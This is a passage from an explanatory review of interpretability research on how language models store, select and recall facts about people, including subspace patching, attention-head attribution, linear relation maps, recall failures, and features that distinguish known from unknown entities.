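Differences in method may explain why birth-year swaps succeeded 2% of the time in RAVEL, while edits shifted Popper's birth year in an orderly way. A swap in RAVEL succeeds only if the model gives the other person's exact year, whereas the rank correlation counts any movement in the right direction. Heinzerling and Inui also edited several layers and tokens, and their clearest results came from a larger model.

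The search method may not be the problem either. The PCA patch swaps so much of the vector that it changes most other answers too, yet it transferred the birth year to new people only 2.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the prize field. The vector at layer 7 may not yet determine the exact year, or the model may get the year from other tokens of the name. If so, no subspace of that vector could transfer the year much more often.

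Linear probes at the same layer show why testing on new people matters. The probes predicted every attribute almost perfectly for laureates in their training data, even in new prompts. For new laureates, they predicted 82% of prize fields correctly but only 1% of birth years. A probe can learn to identify each training laureate and memorise that person's birth year without finding any direction that represents birth years in general.

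Some attributes may be impossible to separate completely. Huang and colleagues found that all five methods trained with labels did poorly on the same pairs of city attributes, such as country and language. Moving Paris to Japan should arguably change the language its people speak, so an Iso score below 100% doesn't always mean a method has failed. The subspaces were also much larger than those from PLS. For most attributes, DAS and MDAS did best with 512 or 2,048 of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

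### A patch that opens an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even a patch that changes exactly the right answer may mislead, because it can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when the patch is along the sum of a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the attribute but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but stays nearly constant on ordinary inputs. The patch picks up the difference between two people from the disconnected direction and writes part of it along the dormant one.

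Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The vectors' components along v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the number, although the third unit still holds 1.

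In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. To test whether a patch relies on these disconnected dimensions, Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched with what was left. If the model really uses the direction, the patch should still work.

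They tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names, once among the MLP neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. In the results below, 100% means that the patch eliminated the model's average preference for the right name, and higher values mean that the patch reversed that preference.

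| What they patched | Loss of preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed the test. Makelov and colleagues explain that every earlier component's output at a position passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. Heinzerling and Inui also patched the residual stream, as did Huang and colleagues, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem.

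"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found single directions in MLP layers where patching changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The change disappeared after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, and patching all the neurons in the layer had a negligible effect. The successful patch therefore doesn't show that the layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location.

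This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't find it. A ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in a wide range of middle layers. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit success score used by Hase and colleagues fell below 0.001. ROME may therefore work by activating an unused pathway through a layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

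### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on DAS and RAVEL, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation may include some of that variation.

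They argue that the detection test rejects even the toy network's third unit, which plainly carries the number. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But that vector is shorter than 1, and patching along a line requires a vector of length 1, which here is (0, 0.894, 0.447). Patching with it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden vector and gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because only one direction affects this network's output and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. The example shows that the toy network is too small for the test, but not that the test fails in GPT-2.

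Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS only had to find a direction that turned "Paris" into "Rome", and that direction would probably not work for other landmarks. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones, as RAVEL does.

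This objection doesn't apply to the Mary and John experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. There, Wu and colleagues emphasize that only 4.2% of answers switched, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a loss of preference can be misleading. If the probability of the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model has lost about half of its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

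When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights can't store anything the model learned about the order of names, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that DAS discovers real structure in these layers.

So a successful patch inside an MLP layer is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the attribute, even when the patch works on new examples. The reply shows that the factual recall experiment provides little evidence about DAS when researchers train it properly, and neither side found a problem with the direction in the residual stream.

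### Newer tests, and subspaces without labels

Researchers still use these methods, often with stricter checks. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models choose a pronoun for someone in a story, such as a technician. A model might use the pronoun the text gave that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype. For each of these mechanisms, swapping a learned subspace in Llama 3.1 8B produced the predicted pronoun 74% to 78% of the time at the best layer.

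The team then tested each subspace on data designed to isolate another mechanism. On the stereotype data, the stereotype subspace succeeded 60% of the time and the subspace for remembered pronouns 65%. The two evidently overlap, which the team would have missed by testing each subspace only on its own data. The same test could check whether subspaces for birth and death years are distinct.

Other recent work confirms that a direction can be easy to read but have little influence on the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that place people in categories, such as Lionel Messi among soccer players and soccer players among athletes. They derived the directions from linear maps between an entity and its category. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 88% of the time,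 and editing along them made the new category more probable than the old one 64% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the figures were 85% and 25%. Despite the low success rate of these edits, Qwen may still use the category through directions that this method misses.

PLS and DAS both need a researcher to name the attribute in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't, but they normally give each feature a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this can break a multi-dimensional feature into many pieces. Suppose a feature fills out a d-dimensional subspace, its vectors have length t, and the autoencoder may use only k directions at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε, it needs at least

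C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k) directions

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a four-dimensional feature and k = 1, halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum by 2³ = 8. If the autoencoder can use all four directions together, four are enough. Birth years might not fill out their subspace in this way, because a single number could trace just a curve through it.

An alternative to the standard autoencoder learns groups of directions and activates a few whole groups at a time, so one group can hold an entire subspace. In Mistral 7B, twelve features selected for responding to names of months accounted for 28% of the standard autoencoder's activity on those words, while two groups selected the same way accounted for 67% of the new autoencoder's activity. The centres of the twelve months formed a ring, in calendar order, inside one group. In GPT-2, the new method also made it easier to identify members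 of a category from a few coordinates, although it reconstructed the original activations less accurately.

The examples are months, days and ages, which are simpler than facts about named people. Finding a group without labels also doesn't show what the group represents or whether the model uses it, so a group that seemed to hold prize fields would still have to pass the same tests as a subspace from DAS, with swaps between laureates.

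## How the question selects one fact about the person

By the middle layers, the vector at "Jordan" holds his sport, his league, his country and much else, some of it in subspaces that researchers can partly separate. The question comes after the name, so it cannot change this vector. Attention heads copy attributes to the last position. Many of them copy the same attribute whatever the question is, contrary to the staged account, in which they copy only the requested one. The right answer scores highest because several imprecise contributions overlap on it.

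### Dividing an answer among components

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia 2.8B, the model Google DeepMind used in its athlete experiments. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", covering ten relations, and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens.

The researchers used *direct logit attribution* to measure how much each component contributes to an answer. The residual stream is a running sum, and the step from it to the logits is nearly linear, so the logit of "basketball" is roughly a sum with one term for each attention head and each MLP layer.

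The researchers then split each head's term by where the head got its information. A head writes a weighted sum of vectors from different positions, so

head's contribution = a₁(z₁·u) + a₂(z₂·u) + … + aₙ(zₙ·u)

where aᵢ is the attention weight on position i, zᵢ is the vector the head copies from there, and u is the unembedding vector for "basketball". Suppose a head gives "Jordan" a weight of 0.6 and "sport" a weight of 0.3, and z·u is 2 at "Jordan" and 1 at "sport". The name then adds 1.2 to the logit of "basketball", and the relation adds 0.3.

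The researchers called a head a *subject head* if the name's share, averaged over all prompts for a relation, was more than ten times the relation's share, and a *relation head* if the relation's share was more than ten times the name's. They called all other heads, including the one in the example, *mixed heads*.

### Heads that answer a different question

Head 20 in layer 16 is a subject head, and Google DeepMind's team had used its weights as a sport classifier. When Chughtai and colleagues applied it to the vector at the final name token, it favoured "Basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan and "Soccer" and "FIFA" for David Beckham. It did not strongly favour any token for Stephen Hawking.

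Subject heads extract the same attributes from a name whatever relation the prompt specifies. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one of them still adds substantially to the logit of "basketball", which the researchers call *misfiring*. A head can also extract attributes of the wrong entity. One of the country heads produced "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because he shares his surname with the country.

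The question could still control a subject head by changing how strongly the head attends to the name, which is how Geva and colleagues had suggested selection works. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries. For example, one head in layer 17 attends more to the name when the answer should be a country or city.

Relation heads, by contrast, respond to "plays the sport of" by raising the logits of many sports, largely regardless of who the athlete is. In the Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head gave "games" the highest score and scored "soccer", "tennis" and "cricket" above "basketball". When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes, the model did no worse on average. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the logits of many sports at once, without raising the correct one more than the others.

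Mixed heads draw on both the name and the relation. For the Jordan prompt, one mixed head in layer 22 added 0.40 to "basketball" and 0.35 to "football" from the name, and 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" from the relation. Its total was highest for "basketball", at 1.43, just ahead of "games" at 1.35.

### How inadequate contributions add up

The table uses invented scores to show how a model can find the right answer even if no group of components ranks it first.

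| Contribution to the logit of | basketball | tennis | Chicago | players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **4** | **5** |

The subject heads alone would give the highest score to "Chicago", the mixed heads to "players", and the other two groups to "tennis", but only "basketball" scores well with all four. If these were the only words in the vocabulary, the softmax would give "basketball" a probability of 83%, compared with 25% using the subject heads alone.

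In Pythia, the four groups contribute similar amounts to the right answer's logit. Subject heads supply 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting several components that lower the logit. The researchers also removed each group's direct effect on the logits and measured the change in the model's loss, which rises as the probability of the right answer falls.

| Direct effect removed | Increase in loss, athlete's sport | Increase in loss, person's country |
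|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 17% | 197% |
| Relation heads | 254% | 235% |
| Mixed heads | 346% | 101% |
| MLP layers | 483% | 256% |

Subject heads thus matter much less for the sport than for the country, probably because mixed heads also carry the athlete's sport from the name. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models add up several simple mechanisms because this requires fewer steps than one precise mechanism. With the softmax, raising some wrong answers a little does little harm as long as the right one ends up well ahead. For example, given "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked "football" first but also had "golf", "baseball" and "quarterback" in its top five.

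The boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the prompts have common, one-word answers. Larger models may select facts more precisely. In Pythia 6.9B, one head raised the score of "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham, although it attended only to the relation's tokens. When the team stopped those tokens from attending to the name, the head favoured the same sports for every player, so information about the athlete had evidently reached the tokens before the head attended to them.

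### One linear map for each question

Attention heads are linear once their attention weights are fixed, so if they do much of the selecting, a single linear map for each relation might take the vector at a name almost directly to the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this idea, mainly in GPT-J. They approximated everything the model computes between the name and the answer by

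answer vector ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the final name token in some middle layer, and the answer vector is the one at the last position after the last layer. The matrix W and the constant b depend on the relation but not on the person. A linear map plus a constant is called an *affine* map.

To see how such a map can select an attribute, let s have just two coordinates, one for sport and one for country, and let the output be two scores:

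basketball = 2s₁ + 0s₂ + 1

baseball = −1s₁ + 0s₂ + 3

If Michael Jordan is represented by (3, 7), he scores 7 for basketball and 0 for baseball. If Babe Ruth is represented by (−1, 7), he scores −1 for basketball and 4 for baseball. Because of the zeros in the map, the country doesn't affect these scores. In a map for the country, the first coordinate would have no effect instead.

Hernandez and colleagues took W from the model itself instead of training it. They computed the *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. Near a particular person s₀, the model's computation F is approximately

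F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

so W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation, placing the other seven in the prompt each time so that the model would give the expected kind of answer. The resulting slopes were too shallow. The actual change in output from one athlete to another was about 2.5 times what W predicted. The team therefore multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

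They then tested the map on new subjects. Its *faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which its top token matches the model's. The dataset had 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common-sense associations and grammar. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. Faithfulness was 78% for athletes' sports and 84% for countries' capitals, but 41% for people's occupations. Across the dataset, faithfulness was much lower when the researchers applied the maps to the subjects' token embeddings, so the maps depend on enrichment.

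To test whether the model uses what the map reads, they ran the map backwards. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. If o and o′ are the model's answer vectors for the two musicians, then adding

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to Davis's vector should make the model say "guitar". In practice, the team inverted only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly add noise. For athletes' sports, such edits produced the new answer 90% of the time. Like the Cause score in RAVEL, this figure ignores side effects on other facts.

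The maps can also reveal several attributes in the same vectors. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the map for sports produced "basketball" from its activations and the map for universities produced "Princeton". Both are correct for Bradley, a basketball player who became a senator.

### Where the maps fail

No linear method scored above 6% faithfulness for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are people or companies. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

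Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, propose that a map's success depends mainly on how strongly a name evokes the answer before any question is asked. In OLMo 3 7B, the maps for capitals were 87.5% faithful and those for people's fathers 7.5%. The team used Jacobians from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" to find which words each name evokes, then checked how highly the model's answer to each question ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, compared with 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models.

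Some high scores have a simpler explanation, because the researchers check only the first token of each answer. OLMo began its answer about the person's university with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying the university.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of the map selects the fact. They combined the constant from one question with the person-dependent term, Ws, from another. The original map gave the right sport for 22 of 24 athletes. Replacing its person-dependent term with the one from a question about playing position still gave the right sport for 21. The constant alone gave the right sport for 6. In a test on countries, the map gave the right capital for 12 of 22, whether the country-dependent term came from the question about the capital or from one about the largest city.

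In the two-coordinate example, the zeros in W select the sport. In OLMo, the constant seems to do much of the selecting by favouring one kind of answer, and the other term favours answers that fit the person. The sum of these two terms resembles the combination of relation heads and subject heads in Pythia. However, both tests paired closely related questions, and a term from a question about an athlete's birthplace might work much less well.

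A failed linear map doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear, either. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce the model's probabilities and found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. They studied properties of sentences, such as tense, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and the results differed between the two models. Hernandez and colleagues had also tried ordinary linear regression for chief executives, but with only eight examples, very few for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

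### Stored facts that a model can't recall

A fact can be readable in a model's activations even when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J almost 12,000 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time.

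In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, first published in February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured how often models fail to recall stored facts when no such distractions are present. They tested 13 models: the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked only at the models' answers because they had no access to the commercial models' weights.

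They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and applied two tests to each:

- **Stored.** The model sees the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It then either continues the passage or answers a question about the missing fact. It passes if it is right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these tasks, without reasoning first.
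- **Known.** The model gets questions without the passage. Two wordings ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. It must be right more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed the second test on 26–34% of all facts without reasoning, and on 11–12% when they could reason before answering. With reasoning, the models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had apparently not stored.

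Rare facts were the hardest to recall. The table compares facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

A wrong answer about an obscure person is therefore weak evidence that a large model never learned the fact. To show that it didn't, a researcher would at least have to try other wordings, supply the context in which the fact usually appears, and let the model reason.

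The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions, so weakness in one direction is enough for a recall failure. The passage may also help the model infer an answer it hasn't memorised, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any model. The researchers conclude that models store the association in both directions, but the multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the direction it learned.

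Small models still often give wrong answers because they never stored the fact. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most experiments on how recall works inside a model use models between these sizes, where a wrong answer could easily mean that the fact was never stored or that it was stored but not recalled. A model may also retrieve facts about someone else. In OLMo, the name of the actor Barry Sobel evoked words including "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

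### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a language model recall where a band first played, even though this requires no chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why, mainly through experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Reasoning helps recall partly by giving the model extra computation. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. For example, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but with the filler it gave the correct year, 2018. A single "Let me think." was not enough. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and very long filler reduced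 the benefit.

The other reason is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement containing the answer and supplied the other facts as context, with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length.

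Additive recall may explain this. Each related fact gives attention heads more positions to copy from, and the heads' contributions could raise the right answer's score above those of its competitors. Gekhman and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations, so this explanation remains untested.

Reasoning can also mislead a model if the model makes up facts while reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact that the researchers could check in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

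*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming, but the paper found that they don't reason their best by default when recalling facts. It also found that reinforcement learning can teach them to access stored facts better.

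## Telling known names from unknown ones

A model that can't recall a fact about someone can still make one up. To decline to answer instead, it needs a signal of whether it has stored anything about the person, separate from the stored facts. The Google DeepMind team found a weak sign of such a signal in Pythia, whose early MLP layers responded more strongly to real athletes' names than to recombined ones. Later studies found clearer signals at the last token of the name, and some evidence that these signals affect whether chat models answer.

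### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as *known* to a model, regardless of its fame, if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as *unknown* if the model got them all wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer, since that could easily be a lucky guess.

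They then analysed the vector at the final name token with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. The researchers call the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary *latents*. Besides its direction in the residual stream, each latent has a vector e that detects it and a constant b. Its activation for a vector x is

a = x·e + b if this exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0

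A latent's *separation score* is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones. If it is active on 70% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, it scores 0.6 for players. To find latents that work for every kind of entity, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. A latent that scored 0.9 for players and 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 for all four types. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

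In Gemma 2 2B, the separation between known and unknown entities improved up to about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best general latent for known entities was in layer 13, and the best one for unknown entities was in layer 15. The first was active on "Michael Jordan" and the second on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". They also distinguished *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

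The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, where they repeated the search for latents, the figures were 76% and 13%. In both models the unknown latent was active more often than the known one, as it should be for new songs, but in Gemma it missed almost half of the titles.

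The latents might just track how predictable a name's tokens are, since the end of a famous name is easier to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations with predictability of 0.067 for Gemma 2 2B's known latent and 0.000 for its unknown latent. But a latent that is active on 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with something that varies over all of them. If it were either on or off, and the tokens that switched it on were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would still be only √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.08. The test is therefore stronger evidence against this explanation for the unknown latent than for the known one.

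### Steering the model towards ignorance or invention

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but only the chat model's training encouraged it to decline questions it can't answer. To see whether the latents affect this behaviour, the team steered the chat model by adding a latent's direction, multiplied by a strength α, at the last token of the name and the tokens that mark the end of the question. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

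On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown latent made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, for all four types of entity. Steering with the known latent slightly reduced refusals. The team compared both with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They also altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown direction, and this greatly reduced refusals.

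Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Turning up the known latent made it invent an answer, and turning up the unknown latent made it decline a question about a well-known player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model, and in Llama 3.1 8B turning up the known latent did not reduce refusals.

The effect of steering depends a lot on its strength. The player Leo Barnhorst was unknown to Gemma 2 2B, and without steering the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At α = 200, it replied that it had no access to personal details. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply was barely coherent.

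Steering also changed how the models extract attributes. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 extract words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. The unknown latent reduced their attention even to known names, and the known latent increased it. Across later heads, the known latent raised attention significantly more than a random latent did in all ten comparisons in both Gemma models. The unknown latent lowered attention significantly more than a random latent did in nine comparisons in the smaller Gemma but only one in the larger. A single signal might therefore affect both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves.

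### The same latents at ordinary strength

Other researchers soon built on these latents. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses them as core components of an unlearning method. But a vector twice as long as the residual stream could affect the answer through pathways the model doesn't normally use, much like the dormant directions that complicate subspace patching.

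Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the original results. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at α = 400 raised the share that the model declined from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown latent at the final name token to a high value within its normal range, near the 95th percentile. The share declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the latent to the much higher value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

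They also swapped the latents' values between the two questions in each of 148 matched pairs, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than those about known entities. Copying the unknown latent's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3.4 points, and copying the known latent's value reproduced 5%. Copying values from the known entity to the unknown one removed 7% of the difference for the unknown latent and 20% for the known latent. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero, but 148 pairs are too few to rule out a modest contribution.

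Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name. Copying the whole vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the vector at the name carries what the model needs to answer, but the known latent alone is not enough.

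The model may represent familiarity along a direction that the autoencoder doesn't isolate. Che and Li therefore subtracted the average vector of known entities from that of unknown ones and repeated the swaps along the resulting direction. They used separate entities to find the direction.

| Model | Making known entities look unknown: share of the difference reproduced | Making unknown entities look known: share of the difference removed |
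|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the direction is almost enough to make the model decline to answer, but removing it barely reduces refusals, which may be because other tokens or later layers carry the same information. Gemma depends on the direction more, but the direction isn't enough by itself to make it decline. Both results suggest that familiarity influences refusal through more than one latent, and in ways that differ between models.

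### A default that recognition switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a longer chain of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million sparsely active features and drew a graph of which features raise or lower others on a given prompt. They then tested the graph by changing those features in the original model.

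The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, but some sport is a sensible continuation for a system that predicts text. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the chat, sport-related features still push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features activate it further, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. In the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups.

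A toy version with invented weights shows how this could work. Let k be the strength of the features for known entities and answers:

unknown name = max(0, 2 − 4k)

can't answer = max(0, 3 + unknown name − 6k)

For Batkin, k = 0, so "unknown name" is 2 and "can't answer" is 5, and the model declines to answer. For Jordan, k = 1, so both values are 0 and neither stops the model from answering "basketball".

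When the team activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". To their surprise, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The toy version behaves the same way, because raising "unknown name" to 2 gives 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, which is still below zero. This result alone therefore doesn't contradict the proposed circuit.

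A more serious problem is that the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and the published examples come from those successes. Given Che and Li's results in Gemma, it would be useful to know what happens in Claude when researchers change these features only within their normal range.

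### A familiar name and the wrong paper

A model can recognise a person's name without being able to recall the fact it is asked for. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for work in the same field. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who carried out the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

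Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None were active for Batson. When the team suppressed these features for Karpathy, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When the team activated them for Batson, the model made up a paper.

In the toy version, if k = 0.6 for Karpathy, "unknown name" is 2 − 2.4 and "can't answer" is 3 − 3.6. Both are negative, so both become 0. Partial recognition therefore switches off the default completely, although the formula doesn't take into account whether the model has stored the titles of his papers. Reducing k to 0.2 brings "can't answer" back to 3.

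Once the model has started to answer, its usual recall mechanisms produce whatever best fits the person and the question. This agrees with the finding that Llama 3 8B uses a lot of information from the name when it gives wrong answers associated with the subject, as it does when it gives correct ones.

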